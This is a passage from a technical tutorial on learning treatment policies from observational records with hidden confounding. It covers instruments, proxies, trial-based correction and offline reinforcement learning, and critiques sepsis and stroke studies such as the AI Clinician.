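The first doctor's patients got the drug 20 points more often and recovered 2 points more often. If the extra prescriptions are the only reason, the drug's effect is 2/0.2 = 10 points, which is correct. The doctor on duty serves here as an *instrument*, which must meet four conditions:

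- Relevance: it changes the chance of treatment.
- Exclusion: it affects the outcome only through the treatment.
- Independence: among people with the same recorded characteristics, it is unrelated to hidden confounders.
- Positivity: every kind of person could have had either value of the instrument.

An analyst can use the files to check whether relevance and positivity hold, but exclusion and independence depend on how the clinic works. A negative control, such as earlier hospital stays, can cast doubt on independence but cannot prove it.

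Small violations matter because the calculation divides by the instrument's effect on treatment. If the second doctor gave better general care that raised recovery by 3 points, the estimate would fall by 3/0.2 = 15 points to −5, and the clinic would withhold a useful drug.

Division also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 files, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 16 points, compared with 3 points in a randomised trial of the same size. The clinic would wrongly reject the drug in about a quarter of samples.

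### When an instrument identifies the best policy

Even a valid instrument reveals effects only for people whose treatment it changes. For people with recorded characteristics x and hidden characteristics u, let d(x, u) be the amount by which the instrument raises the chance of treatment, and g(x, u) the effect of treatment. The instrument changes the average outcome at x by the average of d · g. Dividing by the average of d gives

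E[d · g | x] / E[d | x] = E[g | x] + Cov(d, g | x) / E[d | x]

The first term on the right is the average treatment effect, whose sign determines the best action at x. The second is bias. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *A semiparametric instrumental variable approach to optimal treatment regimes under endogeneity*, assume that the covariance is zero, meaning that no hidden factor changes both how people respond to the instrument and how they respond to the treatment. They prove that the best policy is then the one that maximises

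E[ s · Y · 1{A = π(X)} / (δ(X) · f(Z | X)) ]

Here Z is the instrument, f(Z | X) is the probability of its recorded value, and δ(X) is its average effect on the chance of treatment. The sign s is +1 for patients whom the first doctor treated or the second left untreated, and −1 for the rest. If d does not depend on hidden factors, the formula also gives each policy's value. In the clinic, the value of treating everyone is (31.5 − 18.5)/0.2 = 65%, which is the correct value.

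The weights divide by δ · f instead of the propensity, so every kind of patient must have a real chance of seeing either doctor, and which doctor they see must affect their chance of being treated. Each record here has a weight of plus or minus 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10. If the clinic had recorded severity, ordinary IPW weights would have been at most 5.

The covariance condition is doubtful when doctors can tell who will benefit. In the earlier clinic, the drug raises recovery by 20 points in the half of patients with a certain trait and lowers it by 30 in the other half. Suppose the first doctor treats 95% of patients with the trait and 25% of the others, while the second treats 65% and 15%. The doctors' treatment rates then differ by 30 points for patients with the trait but only 10 for the others. The instrumental variable estimate is (0.5 × 0.3 × 20 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 30)/0.2 = +7.5 points, but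 the true average effect is −5. Based on this estimate, the clinic would treat everyone and lower average recovery by 5 points compared with treating no one, even though all four basic conditions hold.

In Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen's simulations, the hidden factor never changes the treatment's effect, so the condition holds by construction. The instrument is also strong, changing the odds of treatment more than tenfold. With 500 records and hidden confounding, the linear policies learned by their method had an average value of 0.92, close to the best possible 0.995, while those learned by two standard methods averaged 0.36 and 0.38. Without hidden confounding, all the methods performed about equally well.

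Their real example is much less conclusive. They used US census data to learn which mothers of two could have a third child and remain in work. The instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, which makes some parents want another. Exclusion would fail if, for instance, two girls or two boys were cheaper to raise because they can share clothes and a room. The instrumental and standard policies both had estimated values of 0.61 to 0.65, with standard deviations above 0.2 across 100 samples. The value estimates also relied on the instrument, so a flaw in it would affect both the learning and the test.

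A less demanding goal is to find the best policy for *compliers*, the people who take the treatment if and only if the instrument encourages it. Cui and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that the analyst can do this without the covariance condition if nobody does the opposite of what the instrument encourages. The analyst treats the instrument as if it were the action and doesn't need to know who took the treatment. This is the right goal if the new policy will also consist of offers that people may refuse, because an offer affects only compliers, but it may be wrong for a policy that overrides people's choices.

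### When an instrument gives only bounds

In *Estimating Optimal Treatment Rules with an Instrumental Variable*, Pu and Zhang (2020) drop the covariance condition and bound each effect within a range. In the clinic with two doctors, suppose that 20% of patients are compliers, 40% would get the drug from either doctor and 40% would get it from neither. The compliers' effect of 10 points contributes 2 points to the average. The files don't show how the other 80% would fare under the opposite treatment, so the average effect could be anywhere from −49 to +31 points. Without an instrument, the range was −60 to +40.

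For each kind of person, Pu and Zhang's learner selects the action with the smaller worst-case regret. It then searches the policy class for the policy that best matches these selections, giving more weight to people for whom a mistake could lead to more regret. In the clinic, the worst-case regret is 49 points for treating everyone and 31 for treating no one, so the learner withholds the drug. That choice has a true regret of 10 points, even with a valid instrument and unlimited data.

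Pu and Zhang applied the method to premature births in Pennsylvania to learn which mothers should deliver at hospitals with high-level intensive care for newborns. Sicker mothers more often went to such hospitals, and the data did not include all their illnesses. As an instrument, they used the extra travel time to the nearest such hospital, comparing the tenth of mothers with the most extra time to the tenth with the least.

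Under the basic conditions, the learned policy's regret could be as high as 14.9 percentage points of infant mortality, which is too large to be reassuring. Pu and Zhang then added an assumption that people who go against the instrument benefit on average from doing so, which lowered the limit to 2.0 points. When they asked whether the better hospital cut mortality by at least 5 points, they could answer for 7,463 of 25,702 births under the basic conditions and for 25,535 with the added assumption. Most of the apparent certainty therefore comes from an assumption that the data cannot confirm.

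Travel time also illustrates how recording more characteristics can weaken an instrument. Mothers on the same street live equally far from each hospital, so the more precisely an analyst adjusts for neighbourhood, the less travel time varies among comparable mothers.

If the lower bound obtained with an instrument is clearly above the upper bound, at least one of the instrument's conditions must be false. The conditions can also be false when the bounds are in the right order.

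### Two proxies for one confounder

A proxy is a recorded variable that imperfectly reflects the hidden confounder. Adjusting for a single proxy, such as earlier hospital stays, usually removes only part of the bias. A second proxy can show how much bias remains after adjusting for the first.

Suppose triage nurses flag 75% of severe patients and a third of mild ones. Among the patients who got the drug, the files show:

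| Treated patients | Earlier hospital stay | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56% | 45% |
| Not flagged | 44% | 60% |
| All | 52% | 50% |

If the flag does not itself affect recovery, the first two rows differ only because flagged patients are more often severe. A change in severity that raises the rate of earlier stays by 12 points lowers recovery by 15 points, or 1.25 points for each point of earlier stays. In the whole clinic, 40% of patients had an earlier stay, 12 points fewer than among the treated, so recovery would be 50 + 1.25 × 12 = 65% if everyone were treated. The same calculation from the untreated patients gives 70 − 15 = 55% if no one were treated, and both numbers are correct even though nobody recorded severity.

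Qi, Miao and Zhang (2021), in *Proximal Learning for Individualized Treatment Regimes Under Unmeasured Confounding*, turn this idea into a method for learning policies. It needs a proxy Z that may influence the treatment but affects the outcome in no other way (the flag), and a proxy W that neither the treatment nor Z affects (the earlier stay). The learner looks for a *bridge function* h that satisfies

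E[Y | Z, A, X] = E[h(W, A, X) | Z, A, X]

and estimates a policy's value as

V(π) = E[h(W, π(X, Z), X)]

In the clinic, h is 115% for treated patients without an earlier stay and −10% for those with one. The average over all patients, 0.6 × 115% − 0.4 × 10%, is again 65%, although neither value is any patient's chance of recovery.

A policy learned this way may use X and Z as inputs but not W. A second kind of bridge function replaces the weights in IPW, and policies learned with it may use X and W but not Z. If both bridges exist, a doubly robust version works for policies that use X alone, and only one bridge has to be right. The analyst must then decide which signs of severity to use for correcting bias and which to give to the policy.

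Two overlap conditions apply. First, every action must have a positive propensity at every level of the *hidden* confounder. If the doctors never treated mild patients, the method would fail, even though the propensities estimated from recorded characteristics could still look moderate. Second, the proxies must vary enough to track the confounder, which is called *completeness*. A yes/no flag cannot distinguish three levels of severity. A flag only loosely related to severity causes a similar problem in practice, because the calculation divides by the difference in earlier stays. That difference is 12 points here, and with 1,000 files its standard error is already almost 5 points.

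The roles of the proxies matter just as much. *Optimal Treatment Regimes for Proximal Causal Learning* (2022) stresses that the investigator must correctly sort the recorded characteristics into ordinary confounders and the two kinds of proxy. Suppose flagged patients also get closer nursing, which raises their recovery rate by 10 percentage points. The calculation then gives a recovery rate of about 62% if everyone is treated and 70% if no one is, so the clinic again rejects the drug.

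Qi and colleagues applied several versions of their method to data from 5,735 intensive-care patients to learn who should have a catheter passed into the heart to measure its function. They used four blood measurements as proxies, two of each kind. One learned policy recommended the catheter for 675 patients, two for about 1,400 and two for about 2,200. Qi and colleagues suggest following recommendations on which most versions agree, or choosing a version by cross-validation. Neither approach would reveal a proxy assigned to the wrong kind, because every version uses the same assignment. The blood tests and the catheter insertion also both took place within the first 24 hours, and a measurement taken after the insertion might reflect its effects.

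### Hidden confounding and thin coverage together

Even with a correct bridge function, a policy can be impossible to evaluate because few people received its actions. In *Quantile-Optimal Policy Learning under Unmeasured Confounding*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine instruments or proxies with pessimism to maximise a chosen quantile of the outcome, such as the median, instead of the average. For a job training programme, a few very large pay rises could make the average misleading.

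The learner sets up equations like the one for h, but for quantiles. With limited data, many functions satisfy these equations almost equally well. In one version of the method, the learner keeps all of these functions and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across them. Chen and colleagues prove that regret, measured in quantiles, shrinks at the usual √(1/n) rate up to logarithmic factors. The data need to cover only the best policy well, as in the results on pessimism without hidden confounding.

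Pessimism protects against uncertainty in solving the equations, but not against using the wrong equations, for example because an instrument violates exclusion.

### Correcting records with a small trial

A trial can measure the confounding bias directly where it overlaps with the records. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, use this to correct estimated treatment effects:

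1. Estimate the apparent effect ω(x) from the records, ignoring hidden confounding.
2. Give each trial participant a score whose average is the true effect. If half the participants got the treatment, the score is 2Y for treated people and −2Y for the others.
3. Subtract ω(x) from each score and fit a simple function of x, such as a straight line, to the differences. This is the estimated correction.
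4. Add the correction to ω(x) for everyone in the records.

In the clinic, the apparent effect is −20 points and a trial would find about +10, so the correction is +30. A trial of 100 patients would estimate the average effect with a standard error of about 10 points. That is too few patients to estimate how the effect varies between dozens of kinds of patient, but it might be enough to estimate a correction with one or two coefficients, which can be added to the more detailed estimates from the records.

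Kallus and colleagues prove that the corrected effects are consistent if the correction has the assumed form. The trial participants must all resemble people in the records, but the records may include people unlike anyone in the trial. The trial also needs overlap between its treatment groups and enough variety among its participants to fit the correction. For example, if all the participants were 50 years old, the trial could not show how the bias changes with age.

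Using trial data to correct observational estimates is least reliable where the correction must be extrapolated beyond the trial's population. Suppose a trial covers ages 40 to 60, and the correction added to the observational estimate is 30 points at age 40 and 25 at 60. A straight line gives 20 points at age 80. If the observational estimate there is −22, the corrected effect is −2, and the policy withholds the drug from 80-year-olds. If the correction actually stays at 25 beyond age 60, the true effect is +3. Holding out some trial participants can reveal a poor fit between 40 and 60, but the trial has no data to test the line at 80.

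### What must carry over between populations

The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike in the trial and in the records. In the clinic where half the patients have the helpful trait, a perfect trial would show an average effect of −5 points. In another town, where 80% have it, the effect is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = +10 points. If neither place records the trait, the two groups look identical in the data, and applying the trial's result to the town leads to the wrong policy.

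*Transportability* theory gives conditions under which results from one population apply to another. The analyst draws a diagram of the causal relationships and marks everything that may differ between the two populations. An effect applies to both if some set of recorded variables accounts for all the marked differences that matter to the outcome. If the clinic and the town had both recorded the trait, the clinic's effects of +20 and −30 would apply in the town, and the analyst would only need to reweight them by the town's shares.

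Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, combine instruments or proxies from several source populations to learn a policy from records with hidden confounders. They use only what each source shares with the target population, and then choose a policy pessimistically. Their bound on regret grows with the difference between the source and target populations and with gaps in the sources' coverage. Adding sources helps only if the causal diagram correctly shows what they share with the target.

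### Confounders missing only when the policy is used

Sometimes the training data include a confounder that the policy cannot use as an input. The law may forbid using a person's income, or a triage tool may have to decide before laboratory results arrive. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, note that analysts commonly drop such variables from the training data as well. This turns a recorded confounder into a hidden one, so a team that deletes income to prevent discrimination can bias all its later estimates.

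The remedy is to adjust with all the variables and restrict only the policy. Let X be the characteristics that the policy can use and U those available only in training. The IPW value is then

V(π) = E[ 1{A = π(X)} · Y / e(A | X, U) ]

Suppose the clinic's archive records severity, but staff will not know it when they use the policy. Treated severe patients who recovered make up 16% of all patients and get a weight of 1/0.8. Treated mild patients who recovered make up 9% and get a weight of 1/0.2. Treating everyone therefore has a value of 20% + 45% = 65%. Dropping severity would give both groups a weight of 2 and produce the biased value of 50%.

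This approach needs unconfoundedness and overlap given X and U together, so the clinic must check the propensities of 0.2 and 0.8 even though its policy never uses severity.

*Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (Arno and Demeester, 2025) applies the same principle to doctors' notes. A language model can turn notes into numbers for a policy to use, but the numbers may lose details that influenced treatment, such as a fever. Experts therefore label those details in the training records. The method uses the labels to compute a doubly robust score for each patient's treatment effect, then trains a second model to predict the scores from the unlabelled notes and other data. In tests with simulated outcomes, this did better than treating the patients most at risk or estimating effects from the notes alone. On real records, the methods chose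 substantially different patients to treat, and nobody could tell which choice was best because the true effects were unknown.

When the number of treatments is fixed, the loss of detail does not always change who gets one. Arno and Demeester prove that the choice stays the same if the error in every patient's estimated effect is less than half the gap between the true effects for the last person treated and the first person left out. If those effects are 10 and 6 points, errors below 2 points do not change the choice. Among thousands of patients that gap will usually be tiny, so the condition will rarely hold, but mistakes near the cut-off reduce the total benefit only slightly.

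Even a correctly learned policy may have a lower value because it cannot use U. In the clinic with the trait, the best policy achieves 60% recovery if it can use the trait and 50% if it cannot. Kim and colleagues estimate this loss by learning one policy with U and one without on half the records, then comparing their values on the other half. An organisation can weigh the loss against the cost of collecting U whenever it applies the policy.

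The confidence interval describes the loss between the two *best* policies only if the regret of both learned policies shrinks faster than √(1/n), and the usual guarantees don't establish this. The test also fails if the two policies are identical, as they would be in the clinic where the drug helps everyone equally and severity is needed to learn the policy but not to apply it.

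## Policies for sequences of decisions

Many treatments involve a series of decisions. Doctors in intensive care adjust a sepsis patient's fluids and drugs over several days, and each dose changes the condition on which they base the next one. Offline reinforcement learning is used to learn policies for such sequences from existing records. The *state* is a summary of the recorded information about the patient at a given moment. The *reward* is the outcome, or the part of it that occurs at each step.

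Unconfoundedness and overlap must hold at every decision in the sequence. Given the recorded history, the next action must be independent of all later potential outcomes, and every action the policy might take must have a positive propensity. Violations that would do little harm in a single decision can accumulate over a sequence of twenty.

### Weights multiply

For a sequence, IPW multiplies the weights of all the decisions in a record:

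V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ Yᵢ · ∏ₜ 1{Aᵢₜ = π(Hᵢₜ)} / ê(Aᵢₜ | Hᵢₜ)

Here Hᵢₜ is patient i's recorded history before decision t, and ∏ₜ means the product over all decisions. A record counts only if every action in it matches the policy.

Suppose doctors make 20 decisions for each patient, each between two equally likely actions. The chance that a patient's record matches a given deterministic policy at every decision is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A hospital with a million records would expect about one match, with an inverse-propensity weight of about a million. Yet checking each decision separately would show excellent overlap, because every propensity is 0.5.

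Policies that only shift the doctors' probabilities keep more of the data, but the loss still compounds. The table gives the effective sample size as a share of the records when the doctors choose action A half the time:

| Policy's probability of action A | After 1 decision | After 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 96% | 46% |
| 70% | 86% | 5% |
| 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.0001% |

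Some estimators weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it. This helps in diabetes care, where blood sugar readings arrive frequently, but not in sepsis care if the only reward is survival at the end, because every decision came before it.

### Working backwards

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids the product of weights. It extends the regression estimator to sequences:

1. For the last decision, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the state and the action.
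2. For each record, use that model to predict the outcome if the policy made the last decision.
3. Fit a model that predicts this number from the state and action one decision earlier.
4. Repeat back to the first decision, then average the predictions for the policy's first action.

Like any regression method, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) extrapolates where an action has no records, and each of its models is trained on the previous one's extrapolations. FQE also needs the state to contain everything in the past that matters for the future.

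FQE can give the wrong answer when the state omits relevant history. Suppose 80% of patients recover if they get two doses of a drug in a row, and 20% recover otherwise. Doctors toss a coin for each dose, so there is no confounding. The state at the second decision includes the patient's blood pressure but not whether they had the first dose. Half of those who get the second dose also had the first, so 50% of them recover. FQE carries this 50% back to the first decision and estimates that 50% would recover if everyone got both doses. The true rate is 80%, which IPW would estimate correctly from the quarter of records with two doses.

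In *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022) prove that this kind of error can grow with the number of steps. In their example, the doctors ignore the hidden factor, no weight for a single decision exceeds 2, and the data are unlimited. The policy's true total reward grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the FQE estimate grows only logarithmically.

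The choice of state can also change what a learner recommends. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the measurements of sepsis patients into 100 clusters and used the current cluster as the state. They then repeated the clustering from four other random starting points. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original one only 26% of the time.

### Hidden confounding at every step

Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, give a simple example of how hidden confounding compounds. Half the patients will recover and half will not, whatever anyone does. The doctors have some sense of who will recover and are slightly more likely to treat those patients each day. Let Γ be the ratio between the two groups' odds of treatment on any one day. (The Γ of the earlier sensitivity model compared a person's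 true odds with the odds estimated from the records.)

Every policy has a true value of 50%. With unlimited data, the IPW estimate for treating every day is Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2)), where T is the number of days:

| Days | Γ = 1.2 | Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 59% |
| 5 | 61% | 85% |
| 10 | 71% | 97% |
| 20 | 86% | 99.9% |

When Γ is 1.2, the doctors treat future survivors on 52% of days and other patients on 48%. Few analysts would worry about that difference in a single decision. After 20 days, however, survival appears to be 86% under a policy of treating every day and 14% under a policy of never treating, even though the drug has no effect.

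Bounds on the value widen just as quickly. If hidden confounding can change each day's weight by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, it can change a 20-day weight by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38. Simply dividing an estimated survival rate of 80% by that factor gives a lower limit of about 2%. More sophisticated methods give narrower bounds, but they must still allow for cases like the one in the table.

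Namkoong and colleagues therefore study a more hopeful case, in which hidden factors affect only one decision and the analyst knows which. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics for sepsis. An emergency doctor told them that unrecorded conditions, such as undiagnosed heart failure, influence this decision, and they assume that later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. The ordinary weights are then correct for every other decision. For the confounded decision, each patient's own outcome counts in full, and only the part of the weight that represents other patients is set to its worst-case value. The program finds that value with a regression in which outcomes below the prediction count Γ times as heavily as those above it.

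In a sepsis simulation with a true Γ of 5, this method could confirm that giving antibiotics immediately was better than withholding them, as long as the assumed Γ was at most 5.6. Bounds that multiplied or divided the whole weight by Γ could do so only up to a Γ of 1.75. The simulation placed all the confounding in the first decision, so it did not test whether real doctors stop using unrecorded information after that. Beyond about ten steps, thin overlap made estimation difficult even without further confounding.

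### Which hidden factors allow a correct estimate

Kausik and colleagues sort hidden factors by how they change over time. They assume that these factors affect the actions and the next state, but that the reward depends only on recorded variables.

If a new hidden factor appears at each step, independent of the past, no method can recover the policy's value from the records. A simplified version of the proof uses two wards. On days when the patient is receptive, the drug always gives them a good day, and on other days it never does. Without the drug, half of all days are good.

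| | Ward 1 | Ward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive days | 40% | 60% |
| Chance of the drug on a receptive day | 60% | 40% |
| Chance of the drug on another day | 40% | 60% |
| Good days if always treated | 40% | 60% |

In both wards the doctors give the drug on 48% of days. Patients are receptive on half of those days, so half of the treated days are good. The two wards' records are identical, but the right policy differs. Over 20 days, constant treatment gives 8 good days in ward 1 and 12 in ward 2, compared with 10 without treatment. The possible error grows in proportion to the number of days. A limit on Γ gives a range for the policy's value, but more records cannot narrow that range to a single number.

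A hidden factor that stays the same throughout a patient's record, such as a genetic condition, is easier to handle. Patients with and without it respond differently over time, so a long enough record can reveal which group a patient belongs to. The analyst clusters the records, estimates the policy's value in each cluster, and averages the results by cluster size. Kausik and colleagues prove that this works under several conditions:

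- the number of groups is known, and none is very rare
- the groups respond clearly differently to some action in a state that both often reach
- the records are long enough for each patient's condition to settle into a stable pattern
- the responses and the policies do not change over time
- the records cover the policy's actions in each group

In a sepsis simulator with the patients' diabetes status hidden, the method did much better than methods that ignored hidden confounding. Each simulated record had 60 steps, but records of real sepsis patients are usually much shorter and end in discharge or death rather than in a stable pattern.

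### Pessimism and hidden confounding

Most offline reinforcement learning methods are pessimistic. Like the single-decision version, they penalise actions that are rare in a given state, or forbid them.

The penalty depends on how often doctors took an action, not on why they took it. In the clinic with unrecorded severity, half the patients got the drug, so giving it and withholding it have the same small penalty, and a pessimistic learner still withholds a useful drug.

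Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, add a penalty for confounding. They train several models, called worlds, each with its own hidden variable and each fitted to the same records. They then evaluate the policy in every world. The variance of an estimated value splits into three parts:

- the randomness of outcomes
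- uncertainty due to limited data
- disagreement between worlds, which they call *delphic uncertainty*

More records reduce the uncertainty due to limited data but not the disagreement between the worlds, because all of them already fit the records. The learner subtracts a multiple of this disagreement from the value of each action.

The penalty discourages an action only if that action is more ambiguous than the alternatives. The clinic's records omit severity and are consistent with two scenarios. If the doctors assigned treatment by coin toss, treating everyone has a value of 50% and treating no one has a value of 70%. If they chose by severity, the values are 65% and 55%. Each policy's value differs by 15 points between the scenarios, so both get the same penalty. The learner therefore still chooses to treat no one, which is wrong if the doctors chose by severity.

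Pace and colleagues also trained policies on records of over 33,000 intensive-care stays after hiding up to 14 variables, such as age and diagnoses. They used the hidden variables to score the policies. With nothing hidden, a standard pessimistic method scored 68.2 and the Delphic method 67.6. With all 14 hidden, the standard method scored 59.3 and the Delphic method 62.2, so the extra penalty recovered about a third of the standard method's loss. A policy that imitated the doctors scored 59.6.

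The scores come from the same hospital records, so anything the hospital never recorded could bias them too. The method also uses only a few worlds, and how much they disagree depends partly on how the researchers built them. It therefore has no guarantee like the one a correct Γ provides, although the analyst doesn't have to choose a value for Γ.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, published in 2018. It learned doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) from the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. The system sorted patients into 750 states, made a recommendation every four hours, and was trained to maximise survival at 90 days. Its developers reported that the learned policy had a higher estimated value than the doctors' decisions.

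Jeter and colleagues criticised the work in 2019, partly because the same kind of evaluation could make never giving either drug look better than the doctors' treatment. The developers accepted that finding but disputed its relevance in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). When the estimator, a self-normalised form of IPW, is used to evaluate the zero-drug policy, it discards every patient who received either drug, so the policy was judged on the healthiest patients. The developers argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way. If it had, it would mostly have recommended no drugs, but on average it recommended more vasopressors than the doctors gave.

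That reply shows that the learned policy differs from giving no drugs, but not that the estimate of its value is unbiased. Self-normalising the weights amounts to assuming that patients the records don't cover would fare like those they do. A policy can also match the treatment of healthier patients more often without withholding every drug. It would be more useful to compare the recorded severity of the patients who carry most of the weight with that of all patients.

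Komorowski and colleagues also restricted the system to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action. This restriction protects against recommending treatments that almost nobody has tried, but it applies to each decision separately. The average record had 14 decisions. Even if doctors had taken the recommended action half the time at every step, only about one in 16,000 records of that length would match the recommendations throughout.

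As another check, the developers used their model to simulate patients under the doctors' own policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data. A model fitted to those data should reproduce that figure, since the records cover everything the doctors did. The match is weak evidence of the model's accuracy under policies that depart from the doctors' decisions.

The critics' evidence had limits too. Jeter and colleagues built their own model on 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this model did not reproduce their system and left out the hard decision of whether to start a drug. They also stressed that their system, the AI Clinician, was "nowhere near ready" for use on patients.

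Gottesman and colleagues tested the evaluation methods on data from 19,275 sepsis patients, with 25 dose combinations and up to 20 decisions per patient. Survival scored +100 and death −100, discounted so that later outcomes counted for less. The doctors' policy scored about 30, and a policy under which nobody died would have scored about 50.

| Method | Result for the learned policy |
|---|---|
| Estimators without self-normalisation | Varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range |
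| A fitted model of how patients change | About 70, better than saving everyone |
| Self-normalised doubly robust estimator | Apparently better than the doctors |
| Self-normalised weighting without a model | No clear advantage |

The apparent advantage in the third row may come from the model, whose overestimates partly carry over to the estimator. The learned policy also tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Almost all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the learning algorithm selected an option for which it had hardly any data.

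### How long a time step should be

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps, during which a patient's blood pressure can collapse. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the steps were coarse and called them an initial compromise. Sun and Tang (2025) point out in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* that most later work on sepsis kept the four-hour steps.

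The order of events within a step matters as much as its length. If a drug raises a patient's blood pressure halfway through a four-hour step, the average for that step already includes the drug's effect. An analyst who treats this average as the state before treatment is adjusting for a consequence of the treatment. Sun and Tang avoid this by pairing the measurements from one step with the treatment in the next. But doctors act on the latest readings, and any reading taken after the first step but before the treatment is missing from the state and can act as a hidden confounder.

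Shorter steps reduce this delay but lengthen the sequence. Sun and Tang's records covered up to 80 hours, which is 20 four-hour steps or 80 one-hour steps. They capped the weights at 1.438 to the power of the number of steps. This cap is about 1,400 after 20 steps and about 4 trillion after 80, so it does little to limit the weights for hourly decisions.

One study compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps did best overall when the learner used a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour, but the pattern changed with a different learning set-up. These scores come from weighted records, so the study is stronger evidence that step length matters than that one hour is the right length.

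### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) addressed a narrower question in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Their policy decides every hour whether to add vasopressin for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. They learned it from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

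| In the other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median hours after the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule scored higher than the doctors' decisions on a self-normalised weighted estimate. In a separate regression, agreement with the rule in a given hour was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

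Overlap is limited even though the sample is large. The doctors started vasopressin in 2,362 patients for whom the rule would also have started it, but the hour matched in only 338 (14%). The rule would have started it in 8,884 of the patients from other hospitals, so fewer than 4% of these patients got the drug when the rule recommended it. The regression uses more of the data because it counts agreement hour by hour, including hours when neither the rule nor the doctors would start. But a patient's treatment can match the rule for many hours and still differ at the hour when the rule would start the drug.

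To assess hidden confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value*. This is the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away an association. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR · (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the reciprocal. The study's E-value was 1.46, so a hidden factor that made agreement with the rule 46% more likely and death less likely by the same ratio could account for the whole result. Ratios of about 1.27 would make the confidence interval include no effect. The records lacked the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much. The E-value also treats the exposure as a single event, while here a hidden factor could influence a new decision every hour.

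The study used whether death occurred in an odd or even time block as a negative control outcome. Agreement with the rule showed no clear association with this outcome, but that is only weak evidence against confounding. Sicker patients are more likely to die, but their severity doesn't affect whether they die in an odd or even block, so the test would miss confounding by severity.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, or when all parts of the reward had equal weight. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91, with an interval of 0.79 to 1.11. The rule is a reasonable candidate for a trial, which Kalimouttou and colleagues recommend before bedside use.

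### A stroke policy that seemed to beat the doctors

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* describes an apparent success that its author, Kihun Rhee, later rejected. The study used records from a larger Korean stroke registry, covering 44,894 patients admitted since 2018, to learn which drugs to give to prevent further clots. It considered two decisions, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, with six options each.

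Weighting was of no use because the learned policy had an effective sample size of 93.6 and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. With two decisions, a weight that large requires estimated propensities of around 3 in 100 million. If those estimates were right, the chance of seeing such a weight among 44,894 patients would be less than one in 20 billion, so the propensity model was almost certainly wrong.

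Rhee therefore relied on FQE. The main reward was a disability score after three months (0 to 6), divided by −6 so that higher was better, with a penalty for death and a bonus for a very good recovery. Some versions added a penalty for getting worse within the first 72 hours. Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from baseline characteristics and subtracted its prediction from the reward.

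| Reward | Estimated gain over the doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month disability | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.0140 |
| Three-month disability and early worsening | +0.0101 | 0.0058 to 0.0145 |
| The same, prognosis subtracted from disability only | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
| The same, prognosis subtracted from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to 0.0075 |
| One-year disability | +0.0133 | 0.0062 to 0.0205 |
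| One-year disability, prognosis subtracted | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to 0.0040 |

The gain of +0.0101 had a p-value of 0.0002, while the fully adjusted gain of +0.0025 had a p-value of 0.291. Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. In Rhee's account, the raw reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival, and subtracting the prognosis removed the credit the policy had wrongly received for this.

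The explanation has a flaw. Baseline characteristics X₀ are fixed before the first decision, so they have the same distribution under every policy. If f(X₀) is the predicted outcome, then for any policy π

value with the new reward = V(π) − E[f(X₀)]

The subtraction lowers the learned policy's value and the doctors' value by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A correct estimator would have found the same gain before and after the subtraction. The raw reward contains baseline severity, but that alone cannot favour one policy over another.

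Part of the drop in the three-month results may reflect a change of goal, because the new reward also left out the penalty for death and the bonus for a good recovery. The one-year rewards give a cleaner comparison because their final rewards, as described, differ only by a function of baseline characteristics. Yet the estimated gain still fell by 0.0137, more than the entire gain in any version. There are three other possible explanations for this drop.

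One is that the policies differ. The learner was apparently run again for each reward, since the effective sample size rose from 0.21% to 2.5% of the records when the three-month reward changed. The subtraction may change the policy that an imperfect learner finds, even though it does not change which policy is best.

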